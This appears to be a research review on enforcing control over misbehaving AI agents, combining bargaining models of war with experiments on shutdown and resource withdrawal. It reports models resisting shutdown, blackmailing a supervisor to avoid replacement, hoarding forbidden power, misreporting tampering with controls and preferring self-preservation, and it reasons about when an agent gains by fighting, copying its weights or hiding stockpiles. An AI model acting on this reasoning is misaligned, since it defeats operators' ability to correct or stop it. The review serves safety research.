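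Part of this difference comes from how Fearon models what an agent loses by fighting. The agent loses c only once, so the loss matters less to an agent that looks further ahead. Fearon also considers a fight that leaves the agent permanently worse off, by c′ every round. The largest step the agent accepts is then c′(1 − δ). If c′ is 0.2, the less patient agent still accepts 0.02 and the patient one accepts 0.002. So the patient agent tolerates a tenth as much as the less patient one, instead of a hundredth, but the conclusion is the same.

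The step formula doesn't apply to the final stage. Fearon observes that when the weaker side has very little left, it prefers to give up quietly, because it would lose more by fighting than it could hope to win. For the less patient agent, this happens once its share falls below 0.2. Starting from an even split, the operators could reach that point in 15 steps of 0.02 and then take the rest at once. For the patient agent, the threshold is 0.02, which would take 2,400 steps of 0.0002 to reach. Gradual withdrawal from a patient agent could therefore be peaceful but too slow to stop it from doing damage.

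The steps are so small because each one also weakens the agent in later rounds. If the operators take something that has no effect on the odds, the largest acceptable cut is c(1 − δ), which is 0.2 for the less patient agent, ten times as large. In graceful degradation, operators could therefore remove a tool that is useless for resistance, such as an image generator, in one large step. Removing credentials or computing power calls for much more caution because they affect the agent's ability to resist.

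Fearon also finds conditions under which gradual withdrawal stalls. Suppose resources have only half as much effect on the odds, so that the operators' chance of winning is 0.25 + 0.5x for any share x short of the whole. An agent with almost nothing still has about a one in four chance, perhaps because it has a spare key and needs little else. The operators can keep taking resources from the less patient agent until they hold 90%. At that point, fighting and permanently keeping the remaining 10% are each worth 1.0 to the agent, so it would resist any further cut. The patient agent reaches that limit much earlier, when it still has 46%.

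### Jumps in the odds and the advantage of moving first

Small steps avoid a fight only if each one has little effect on the operators' chance of winning. Suppose the operators next take an administrator's key, which is a negligible share of the agent's resources but raises their chance of winning from 50% to 70%. If the less patient agent accepted this, it would keep about 0.5 for this round and enter the next with a 30% chance of winning, when fighting would be worth 3 − 2 = 1. Accepting is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 and fighting now is worth 3.0, so the agent fights.

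Fearon adds that such a jump brings war only if one side is already dissatisfied, meaning it would rather fight than live with the current division forever. Operators who are content with the current division can leave the key alone, but those who have just caught the agent falsifying logs and believe they would probably win may well prefer a fight to leaving the agent with half the resources.

Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that the same mechanism explains several kinds of war. The weakening side demands at least as much as it could win by fighting now, but the strengthening side can't credibly promise to leave it that much later. In Powell's model, conflict is unavoidable when the shift in power from one round to the next, measured by what each side could secure by fighting, exceeds what peace would save. For example, if fighting destroys a fifth of what is at stake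 and both sides are patient, the weakening side will fight if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than 25 percentage points, even if it would receive everything saved by avoiding the fight.

The declining side tolerates a smaller shift in power when its opponent makes the offers. Powell shows that if the dissatisfied side makes them, a sudden jump of any size in its odds of winning can bring war, provided the declining side is patient enough. Operators are usually in the position of making the offers, since they decide what to withdraw without asking the agent. When the declining side makes the offers, a jump must be at least 25 points to guarantee war in the same example, because that side keeps the savings from peace as a cushion.

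Pre-emptive war fits the same pattern. If attacking first gives an advantage, a side that waits hands that advantage to its opponent, which is a shift in power. If fighting would destroy a fifth of the pot, patient sides can't sustain peace when either side's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher if it attacks than if it is attacked. An agent may have a large first-move advantage, since it can copy its weights or create keys before its operators act but not after they have cut its access. The operators have the same advantage if they cut access without warning, but announcing a withdrawal gives the agent the chance to move first.

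Goldstein applies the theory to shutdown. An AI that agrees to an off-switch becomes less powerful, and compromise is unusually hard when the bargain itself shifts power. The main shift comes when the operators gain the switch, before they use it. The same reasoning seems to cover throttling, because operators who can cut an agent to a tenth of its speed at will can probably cut it to zero. A gentle first use of a rate limiter may therefore matter less to a far-sighted agent than its installation.

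### Stops that give the agent no move

In Fearon's model, the size of each loss of power matters because the agent can choose to fight before the loss takes effect. Abrupt shutdown without notice removes that choice, though an agent that expects a shutdown may still act beforehand.

Fearon's model doesn't include surprise terminations, but they are simple to add using his numbers. Suppose the operators leave an agent with half the resources, but in each later round they terminate it without warning with probability h. If the less patient agent waits one round before fighting, it can expect 0.5 + 0.9 × (1 − h) × 3.0. This is less than the 3.0 it gets from fighting now if h is above about 7%. For the patient agent, the threshold is about 0.04%, or one chance in 2,400 per round.

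So a policy of sudden termination can provoke the resistance it is meant to prevent, particularly from agents that care about the distant future. The calculation assumes that the agent's behaviour doesn't affect h. An agent that can lower h by behaving well, or by hiding its misbehaviour, has less reason to fight.

Together, these models suggest the hypothesis that very small steps, and complete stops that the agent neither learns of nor expects, provoke the least resistance, while large partial cuts announced in advance provoke the most. An agent facing such a cut knows that it will soon be much weaker, has time to act first, and keeps enough resources to go on resisting if its first attempt fails. An announced termination gives the agent an even stronger motive to resist, since accepting is worth 0 and fighting 3.0, but leaves it nothing to fight with after the deadline.

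### How well the assumptions fit AI agents

Fearon assumes that each side knows the other's costs, patience and odds, which operators would need to know to choose a safe step. Suppose they believe that fighting would cost the agent 2, and therefore cut its share by 0.02, when the true cost is 1. Fighting is then worth 4.0 to the less patient agent and accepting is worth 3.9, so it fights. An error this large is easy to imagine. Goldstein points out that AI benchmark scores don't translate into a chance of winning a conflict, that AIs behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations, and that many humans will assume an AI could never win.

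Each side may also misrepresent its strength. Baliga and Sjöström (2013), in *Bargaining and War*, review a model in which a poor country may be tough or weak and its rich neighbour can't tell which. A weak country sometimes builds up its weapons to look tough and extract a payment. So the neighbour sometimes refuses to pay, and if the country is tough, war follows. Operators would face a similar problem if an agent threatened to cause damage if they restricted it. An agent might also prefer to look weaker than it is, so that its operators take fewer precautions.

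Even with full information, two sides can be at peace while preparing to fight. In another version of the model, each country divides its resources between weapons and consumption before they bargain. Suppose the poor country has 1 unit, the rich one has 8, and war would cost the poor country 0.5. The poor country puts its entire unit into weapons, and the rich one puts in 2 of its 8. The rich country then gives the poor one 1.5, and no war occurs. Both countries arm because weapons improve the terms they can get. Fearon's model leaves out this decision, so it predicts that an agent will accept small cuts but not whether the agent will hoard resources in the meantime. Cutting in small steps gives the agent more time to hoard.

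Another assumption is that operators can make the steps as small as they like. They can cut computing time by almost any amount, but a credential either works or it doesn't. Copies of an agent are in between. If the 200 copies of the coding agent together represent its half of the resources, each copy is worth 0.0025. The less patient agent would accept losing eight copies at once, while the patient agent would resist losing even one. Fearon shows that however finely the operators divide the resources, a sufficiently patient agent will fight over the smallest piece if the operators insist on taking it. Powell replies that the two sides can still reach a deal over indivisible things, because they could draw lots with the same odds as a fight and avoid the losses from fighting. The obstacle is that nobody can make the loser respect the result.

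The theory also assumes that the agent wants resources in every future round and will fight for them when it expects to gain by fighting. Thorstad's objection to the shutdown theorems, that an agent may give weight to people's requests, applies here too. Thornley's proposal for agents with no preference about when they stop also applies, although such agents could still fight over a smaller budget. An agent that cares only about its current task has a short horizon. With δ = 0.5, an even chance of winning is worth 1 to it, less than the 2 it would give up to fight, so it accepts cuts of any size.

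Finally, the agent must have a real chance of winning. Goldstein restricts his analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power, because much weaker systems pose little threat and humans could do little against much stronger ones. In the worked example, fighting is worthwhile only if the chance of winning exceeds 20% for the less patient agent or 2% for the patient one. A single coding agent on a well-monitored network may have a smaller chance than either. But it might lose less by delaying a cut by an hour or hiding one key than by fighting all-out, and the less an agent loses by resisting, the smaller the step it will tolerate. The model's most serious weakness as a guide to current agents is probably that it treats resistance as a single gamble with heavy losses, when much of it may involve little loss and be hard to detect.

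Withdrawing resources also leaves an agent with less to lose. Baliga and Sjöström cite work by Beviá and Corchón on the opposite case, in which giving resources to a potential attacker can prevent a war. The attacker becomes more likely to win, but it has more to lose from defeat and less left to take. Which effect is larger depends on the case. By the same reasoning, operators who take away nearly everything an agent values make it less able to fight but also give it less reason to avoid fighting.

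### Paying an agent to accept decline

If the weakening side fights because it gets too little from peace, the other side could offer it more. In Fearon's example, accepting a cut of 0.10 is worth 2.2 to the less patient agent and fighting is worth 3.0, so an immediate transfer worth 0.8 would make it willing to accept. If the agent sees only an even chance of receiving the transfer, the offer has to be 1.6, and if it sees a one in ten chance, the offer has to be 8, out of a pot worth only 10. Whether the operators can offer enough therefore depends largely on how likely the agent thinks they are to deliver.

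Goldstein suggests giving AIs property and contract rights, an idea he developed with Peter Salib. In their basic game, humans and a misaligned AI each choose whether to attack the other or leave it alone. Attacking is better for each side whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did. Salib and Goldstein argue that enforceable rights would let the two sides trade repeatedly, which would give each a reason to keep the other around. The prospect of trade makes peace more valuable in general, but it gives less reason for peace to an AI whose operators have already decided to remove it, since that AI can't expect much future trade.

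Other proposals concern specific bargains. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers AIs that secretly pursue their own goals but have less than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI expects more capable models to replace it soon, and those models may not share its goals. It might therefore accept payment to reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research, or report security holes. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* also recommends explaining the situation to AIs and offering them alternatives to working for humans.

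Redwood Research says the main difficulty is making human promises credible to the AI. AIs aren't legal persons and can't enforce a contract in court, so Redwood proposes that developers pay a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. This would help only if the AI trusted the trustees more than the company. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. Patient agents would mind this delay less, which helps because they are the ones that resist small cuts.

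The AI must also believe that the offer is real. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that humans have a lot of control over what an AI sees and remembers. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* describes how developers can train false beliefs into a model by fine-tuning it on invented documents. A model that has seen many tests could reasonably suspect that an offered deal is another test, designed to make it confess so that its developers can retrain it. Even if the offer is genuine, someone may later seize the payment, and future managers or governments may not feel bound by the deal.

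The taxonomy is more optimistic than Redwood Research about solving this problem, and favours payments that arrive soon, that the AI can verify, and that nobody can take back. This seems the better approach for an agent under enforcement, because the agent doesn't have to trust people who are disabling it. But the taxonomy also warns that AIs could use freely spendable resources to gain power. In Fearon's terms, a payment in computing time or money would return some of the strength the operators had just removed. If the agent cares about a cause, a donation to it avoids that problem.

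The operators have to trust the agent as well. They can check a reported security hole immediately, but an agent's promise not to resist later cuts is much harder to verify. Its incentive to keep promises may also change as it becomes more capable. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models two successive agreements between humans and an AI. In its model, the more independent of humans the AI becomes, the less it loses by giving them a smaller share. Humans can halt the transition to a more independent AI after the first agreement, which protects them but gives the AI less reason to rely on the second.

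Dormancy depends on promises more than any other response does. A suspended agent can't do anything if its operators decide never to resume it, so it has to judge before the suspension whether they will keep their word. Preserving the agent's weights does let the operators bargain with it later, which they couldn't do if they had deleted them. The taxonomy describes developers withdrawing a model from service, then offering it some resources in exchange for reviewing its old work and identifying where its copies had secretly sabotaged safety research. By then the model has few other ways to advance its goals, so it might accept a modest offer.

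## Experiments in which models learn they will be shut down

The bargaining models predict resistance when an agent learns of a loss in advance, can still act, and expects to gain by acting. Since 2025, researchers have put language models in roughly this position many times. They typically give a model a task and some tools, warn it partway through that a shutdown is coming, and record what it does next.

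### A shutdown warning partway through a task

In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Each model worked through a list of maths problems and ran a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would start a script that shuts the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer further problems anyway.

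Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when they had no instruction to allow it. An instruction to comply in the user's message reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials when told to comply even if this interfered with its task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

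Schlatter and colleagues found that some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. Models obeyed this instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This is awkward for operators, because they would normally put a permanent rule about shutdown in the system prompt.

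Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a simpler explanation than a drive to survive. The company's interpretability team built a similar environment and read the reasoning of its own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted the model as compliant only if it ran the shutdown command immediately, so pausing to save its answers counted as a failure. They ran 1,000 trials of each version.

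| What the model learned | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Shutdown is coming, with no earlier instruction about it | 7% |
| The same, after an instruction to comply with any shutdown | 84% |
| The same, after an instruction that shutdown comes before everything else, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace it after a wipe | 100% |
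| Shutdown comes only after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

When the model was told to comply with the shutdown but didn't, it wrote that it had to finish the task or avoid losing its answers. In 89% of these failures, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 trials each.

Meanwhile, Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research had also tested clearer instructions and found that some resistance remained. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's prompts in its own environment and confirmed that they worked less well than Google DeepMind's prompt. One possible reason is that Google DeepMind's prompt also explained how to comply. Gemini had sometimes stopped issuing commands altogether, treating this as the way to accept a shutdown.

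Both groups connect the resistance to the unfinished task, but the significance of that resistance is disputed. Thorstad notes that the problem lies largely with one of thirteen models and that no model caused serious harm. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post objected that a clear instruction may outweigh the reasoning behind instrumental convergence without removing it. A co-author of the post replied that resistance for the sake of an assigned task is much easier to prevent than a general drive to survive, because developers can add a rule that shutdown takes priority.

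The author's reply is reasonable for an agent that follows instructions. But operators usually take enforcement action because an agent hasn't followed its instructions. The coding agent that falsified its test logs may also ignore a rule about shutdown, and it always has some task to finish.

Apart from the threat to wipe and replace the model, these comparisons changed the instructions or the timing of the task but not how the shutdown was enforced. The model also had unusually long notice, because in most versions the shutdown came only when it asked for another problem, so it could take other actions first.

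### A threat of replacement

Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested a more explicit threat in *Agentic Misalignment*. In the scenario that Thorstad describes, Claude 4 read fictional company emails and learned that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The study covered 16 models, and several resorted to blackmail in 79% to 96% of runs, according to Hryszko (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?*

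Lynch and colleagues also tested the threat of replacement without a conflict over goals. Models still resorted to blackmail when the replacement had the same goals. An agent that cared only about its goals would have little reason to resist such a successor, unless it doubted that the successor was capable or that the company had described it accurately. The unfinished task, which explains the maths experiment, therefore doesn't fully explain the blackmail.

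However, some of the blackmail may not have been a response to the threat of shutdown. Hryszko reports that Gomez (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 used compromising information as leverage without any goal conflict or imminent threat. The effect of the threat is the difference between the blackmail rates with and without it, which may be smaller than the headline rate.

Hryszko ran 2,400 trials of a simplified version on four models. In every trial, the emails revealed a plan to decommission the model and install a competing system, and only the background text varied. One text neutrally described the company, another described 18 months of trusted collaboration, and a third reported doubts about AI and a coming performance review. Gemini 2.5 Pro turned to blackmail or other coercion in 41.5% of trials with the neutral text, 19.0% with the trusting one and 37.5% with the distrustful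 one. The other three models did so in no more than 7.5% of trials with any text, too rarely to compare the texts' effects clearly.

The trusting text also assured the model that it wasn't in a test. This assurance probably doesn't explain the drop, since Lynch and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed more often when its reasoning treated the scenario as real. But the trusting text's effect depended on whether the model had a private space to reason. In a further 600 trials with Gemini, the text cut coercion from 42% to 20% with that space and from 42% to 35% without it, and the smaller drop could be due to chance.

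### Approved ways to respond

Gomez also tested a remedy in the blackmail scenario. According to Hryszko, giving ten models a channel for raising concerns with an outside authority reduced blackmail from 38.73% of runs to 1.21%. The models still learned of the threat in advance, but they had a legitimate way to respond.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, found a similar pattern in more ordinary work. They gave ten models seven tasks, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut that usually broke the rules. In one task, an agent had to submit its analyses before the operators decommissioned its machine, and in another it had to preserve a training run before a cost control ended it. The agent could use the approved tools to request an extension, or take the shortcut of interfering with the shutdown controls.

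Agents took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 trials, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 for none. The rate was 1.9% when the approved procedure was available and the rules were clear, and 17.6% when the researchers blocked that procedure. Their review of the records supported 83 of the cases, and in 74 of those the agent had tried the approved procedure first.

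These figures cover all seven tasks, some of which involved no shutdown. Still, they suggest a risk in graceful degradation. If operators remove the tools for saving work or asking for help before the tools for getting around controls, they recreate the condition that produced the most rule-breaking. In a small follow-up on the three tasks with the most rule-breaking, Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 trials when the approved procedure was blocked. Adding an approved way to report the problem cut this to 4 of 18, but so did a reminder of the policy.

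Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also found final reports that didn't match what the agent had done. One Gemini model changed the controls that would have ended a training run, then reported that it had avoided bypassing them. An operator who read only the report would have believed the controls had stayed in place, although the mismatch doesn't prove deliberate deception.

### Stop requests to newer models

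In October 2026, Biyani and colleagues tested seven recent models by inserting 63,000 stop requests into recorded sessions. The requests had six wordings, ranging from a bare stop order to a notice that an emergency had taken priority. A model could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from its real operator. It could then stop, ask for a delay, refuse or carry on with the task.

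Models failed to stop much less often than in the maths experiment, at rates of 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% in the three sets of tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% in every set. Qwen 3.8 27B, a smaller model with downloadable weights, reached 11.7% in Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks.

The signature check seems to have greatly reduced failures to stop. In earlier runs without it, Qwen failed to stop in 47.5% of Terminal-Bench trials and Fable 5 in 23.0%, compared with 0% for Fable 5 once the check was added. An agent that can't verify a request has good reason to hesitate, because an attacker could have planted it. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 fake requests that the researchers planted in files and query results, while Fable 5 stopped for one.

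But some agents confirmed that a request was genuine and still didn't stop. Such cases made up 60.8% of the failures in sessions recorded from real developers' work. In one benchmark test, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and asked for a delay because its fix was finished but not submitted. Under Anthropic's definition, the request would be an objection if the agent stopped after its operators refused, but the test ended before they could answer.

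Unfinished work contributed to the failures here too. Of the six messages, a notice that the requesting team had cancelled the task led to the fewest failures in every set, although it didn't explicitly order the agent to stop. In Google DeepMind's experiment, models likewise complied once they had submitted their answers. Operators may therefore meet less resistance if they cancel an agent's task when they stop the agent.

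The timing of the request had a less consistent effect. In a set of software repairs, failures rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of a session to 1.2% in the last, partly because more agents wrote that they were nearly done. On Terminal-Bench, failures peaked in the middle of the session, and in the developers' sessions timing made little difference.

### What survives the stop

If agents care whether a shutdown is permanent, they should resist dormancy less than deletion. Google DeepMind tested this most directly by threatening to wipe and replace the model, which had no effect on Gemini, o3 or o4-mini. But the team added the threat to instructions that already produced 100% compliance, so it could have reduced compliance only by overriding a very clear order. A weaker effect might have appeared if the team had added the threat to the versions with 7% or 84% compliance.

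Google DeepMind intended the threat to raise the stakes, but it may also have made the model more likely to comply, since on Thorstad's interpretation it gave the model a reason for the shutdown.

*Survive at All Costs* (2026) found that the rate of risky choices by Qwen3-8B, a small model, rose from 8.2% to 46.4% when the prompt stressed that its mission mattered most and that after shutdown it could no longer help anyone and would "become nothing". Either the emphasis on the mission or the emphasis on the finality of shutdown could have caused the increase. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, by contrast, found that adding existential framing to a task already described as critical lowered the rate of shortcuts by only half a percentage point.

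In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models 1,000 decisions about whether to replace a deployed system with a candidate that scored slightly higher. Each model made every decision twice, once as the deployed system and once as the candidate. A model showed self-preservation bias if it recommended keeping the deployed system in the first role but replacing it in the second. The rate of this bias exceeded 40% in 13 models, and ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a fast version of Grok 4.

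The answers depended on how the two systems were related. When the prompt described the candidate as a fine-tuned version of the deployed system, the rate fell from 76.6% to 67.9% in one version of Qwen3-30B and from 33.2% to 16.7% in another. The second drop is less certain because that model's baseline varied by about 15 points between runs. In a separate test with real products, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro in 89% of trials but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 27%.

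A model could also score high on this test by arguing for whichever side the prompt assigned it. Migliarini and colleagues compared both roles with a neutral judge and found that models departed from the neutral verdict more in the deployed role than in the candidate role. The bias therefore lies mainly in opposing replacement, but a model playing the part of a threatened system might give the same answers. A low score can also reflect too much deference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, often accepted replacement by systems with lower scores.

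Models may accept a related successor because they treat it as a continuation of themselves. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, tested this by training five models on different meanings of "I". Different versions learned that "I" meant their weights, running process, model family, goal or preferences. The training dialogues defined what the model was and when it ended, but included no wish to continue. The researchers then proposed shutting each model down, deleting its weights and giving its work to another system. The table shows how often the models approved.

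| What "I" means to the model | Identical replacement | Unrelated replacement |
|---|---|---|
| No added definition | 47% | 58% |
| Its weights | 74% | 18% |
| Its model family | 74% | 28% |
| Its goal | 95% | 52% |
| Its preferences | 84% | 13% |
| Its running process | 11% | 5% |

The versions that identified with their weights usually accepted shutdown if the same weights continued elsewhere. They rejected proposals to delete every copy of those weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models did. Keeping the weights might therefore make such an agent more willing to stop. It would do little for an agent trained to identify with its running process, because that agent learned that it ends when the process ends, even if someone saves and replays its context, so dormancy would be as final for it as termination.

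This is an inference, since Hao and Ho didn't test a pause and recorded only the models' stated choices. It also depends on a self-conception that models may not have without special training. The original models regarded an identical system as themselves in fewer than 1% of answers, and they accepted an identical replacement slightly less often than an unrelated one, so a promise to preserve the weights may mean little to them.

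### Behaviour inside a notice window

In all of these experiments, the model learns that it will be shut down and has some way to respond. In the maths problems it could act before triggering the shutdown, and in the blackmail scenario it had until 5 p.m. Biyani and colleagues allowed the agent one reply, and a second if it checked the signature. Hao and Ho went further and asked for the model's approval, which operators would be unlikely to do with a misbehaving agent.

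These experiments measure how models behave between learning that they will be shut down and the shutdown itself, so they provide little evidence about shutdown without notice. They also don't show whether longer notice leads to more resistance. Failures were far more common in the maths experiment than in the tests that allowed one reply, but the models, tasks and definitions of failure all differed. A direct test would give the same agents the same task and vary only the length of the notice.

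To test whether the suddenness of a shutdown matters, researchers would have to measure what agents do before they are stopped. They could tell one group of agents that misconduct leads to immediate termination and another that it leads to throttling, then compare how often each group misbehaves, hides its misconduct or hoards resources. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their tests, which would count an agent as fully compliant if it manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown. They suggest experiments in which agents can influence whether a request arrives.

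They also note that their tests cover only goals given in the prompt. An agent with a misaligned goal from training might resist more. The models may also recognise that they are being tested. Other language models, acting as judges, put the average probability that a session was an evaluation at 0.79 for the developers' sessions with a stop request, and at least 0.95 for the two sets of benchmark tasks. This is a particular problem for research on enforcement, because an agent that expects no real shutdown has little reason to prepare for one.

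### How easily training changes the response

Developers can train a model to resist shutdown without much difficulty, sometimes by accident. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on answers that treat its continued operation as worth preserving. The model later acted as a university help-desk assistant in a conversation about an account migration. It argued for its own continuation strongly enough to score 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, but didn't refuse or deceive anyone.

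Training data can induce resistance to shutdown without mentioning shutdown. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* reports an automated search for small datasets that resemble ordinary training material but induce unexpected behaviour. The search produced 6,575 datasets of about 150 examples each, covering eight behaviours, including resistance to shutdown. When 21 machine learning researchers tried to predict the effects of a sample of 64 datasets, they were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

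Only eight of those 64 datasets came from searches targeting shutdown resistance, yet 67% of the sample increased it. The researchers suspect this happened because fine-tuning on their datasets made the model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, which it had often answered with disclaimers or standard refusals. The effects were often modest, and some disappeared when the researchers trained the model again. A company should nevertheless retest how its coding agent responds to shutdown after any further training, even on unrelated material.

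There is less evidence that training can make models accept shutdown. Training agents to have no preference about when they stop has worked in small grid environments but only partly in language models. In Hao and Ho's experiment, greater acceptance was a side effect of training models to redefine "I". The versions that more readily accepted an identical replacement also approved making a copy of themselves in 42% to 53% of answers, compared with 15% before training, even though the copy did not benefit the task. Training the coding agent to identify with its weights might make it easier to stop one of its 200 copies, but harder to keep the agent from favouring more of them.

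## Experiments in which models run short of resources

An agent that learns it will be shut down faces a single loss, whereas one under throttling or graceful degradation keeps operating with fewer resources and may expect to lose more. Researchers have put models in situations comparable to the second by letting energy, computing capacity or money run low, usually in a simulation. Their experiments bear on three fears about gradual withdrawal: that the agent will hoard whatever it can still reach, turn to desperate measures as its permitted options run out, and deceive its operators to slow the decline. "Desperate" here describes behaviour and implies nothing about feelings.

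### Which experiments follow an agent as its resources fall

An agent that is losing resources can see the decline and act on it, unlike one that simply starts with few. The experiments differ in how far they capture this distinction.

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, built a grid world in the style of Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which agents compete for resources. Each agent spends 1 unit of energy per step to stay still and 2 to move, and dies when it runs out. In the harshest trials, two agents start side by side with 20 units each and the grid has no other energy, so both lose energy at every step.

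In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) gave four copies of a model 13 turns to survive. Each copy lost one unit of power a turn, and the experiment compared three starting supplies. The copies could top up their power, so many never went through a sustained decline.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) sends a single agent up to 12 messages of rising pressure while it tries to finish a task. In one of the six message series, the agent reads that its processing power is falling from nearly full to under 1%. In *Survive at All Costs*, an agent handles a company's accounts through two profitable years and three loss-making ones, knowing that consecutive losses will get it dismissed.

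In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) measured what happens inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 in stressful situations. Anthropic's shorter account of the same study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), includes a coding session in which the model is using up its budget of tokens, the short pieces of text that it reads and writes.

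| Experiment | What falls | What the results record |
|---|---|---|
| Masumori and Ikegami, two-agent trials | Energy, at every step | Whether the agent attacked at any point |
| Mohammadi and Yavari | Power, by one unit a turn unless the agent takes more | Totals for the whole run, at three starting levels |
| Sehwag and colleagues | Computing capacity, as the messages describe it | The message after which the agent first misbehaved |
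| *Survive at All Costs* | The company's results, bringing dismissal closer | False reports in each year |
| Anthropic | The token budget of a coding session | Activity inside the model, in one example |

All of these experiments follow an agent over time in some sense, but only the token budget limited the model's own work outside a fictional setting. In PropensityBench, the messages describe a loss that doesn't actually happen, and the financial agent loses nothing until someone dismisses it. None of the experiments compares agents that lose resources slowly with agents that lose the same total in a single step. They can therefore show what agents do during a decline, but not whether a sudden cut would have gone better.

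### Hoarding

Fearon's bargaining model leaves out stockpiling, and Mohammadi and Yavari's simulation comes closest to covering it. An agent needs 12.5 units of power to last all 13 turns. It can draw up to 5 units a turn from a shared battery, or take 10 units at a time from a city grid that supplies hospitals and homes. The prompt forbids using the grid and describes doing so as a major ethical violation.

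Agents start with 30, 15 or 10 units. They need no more if they start with 30 or 15, but with 10, each is 2.5 units short. The battery holds exactly the 10 units that the four agents then need in total. Mohammadi and Yavari tested 11 models, with ten runs at each level. For six of the models, the table gives the four agents' average combined number of grid uses per run.

| Model | Start with 30 | Start with 15 | Start with 10 | Agents surviving from a start of 10 |
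|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 30.8 | 34.2 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 34.3 | 36.0 | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 27.6 | 31.3 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B version) | 18.0 | 23.2 | 21.0 | 97.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 67.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 45% |

Some models took far more than they could use even when they had plenty. The study's "Greed Index" divides the total a group takes by the 50 units that four agents need to survive. When each agent started with 30 units, o4-mini's groups took an average of 296 more, for an index of 5.92. When each started with 10, the groups took 352, for an index of 7.04, so most of the hoarding occurred even without scarcity.

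Much of the increase also came while agents still had enough to survive. Gemini 2.0 Flash used the grid 9.6 more times when the starting supply fell from 30 to 15, which was still enough, and only 1.7 more times when it fell from 15 to 10. Qwen 2.5 72B showed the same pattern. In a published log, a Gemini agent had 16 units on turn 5, nearly twice what it needed for the rest of the run, but described this as "dangerously low" and took more from the grid. Operators who cut an agent's resources to a level that still covers its permitted work therefore can't assume that the agent will treat that level as enough.

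Mohammadi and Yavari report that five of the 11 models changed their use of the grid significantly as supplies shrank. One of the five, Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, went from 0 to 0.9 uses per run. Claude 3.5 Haiku rarely used the grid at any supply level, and more than half of its agents died when they started with 10 units, although dividing the battery equally would have kept all four alive.

The prompt explains part of the hoarding. It gave each agent the primary goal of surviving by maintaining its power, encouraged action over lengthy negotiation, and set no penalty for holding a surplus, so hoarding was a crude way to pursue an assigned goal. A coding agent whose resources are being withdrawn for misbehavior has no such instruction, although it may still have reason to seek spare computing time for its task. The simulated loss was also steady, and no person imposed it. When people are withdrawing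 the resources, they may withdraw more if they see a stockpile, which gives an agent a reason to hide one.

A few sentences were enough to change how much the agents hoarded, so the hoarding doesn't look like a fixed drive to accumulate. In some runs, after each use of the grid, the researchers added a sentence to the agent's view of its situation saying that it felt strong guilt and an impulse to rectify its mistake. They added a similar sentence about satisfaction after acts of sharing. From a start of 10 units, these additions cut grid use from 36.0 to 8.2 in Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 31.3 to 6.9 in Qwen 2.5 72B. Describing the same feelings once, at the beginning of the prompt, worked about as well for Gemini (8.5) but much less well for Qwen (20.8).

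Masumori and Ikegami's larger simulations also had mixed results. When energy was plentiful, most GPT-4o-mini agents reproduced as soon as they had the necessary 150 units, though a substantial minority first built up a bigger reserve. In a world with two rich patches of energy, GPT-4.1-mini agents stopped exploring once they had plenty of energy and the population had reached its limit, while GPT-4o agents continued to explore.

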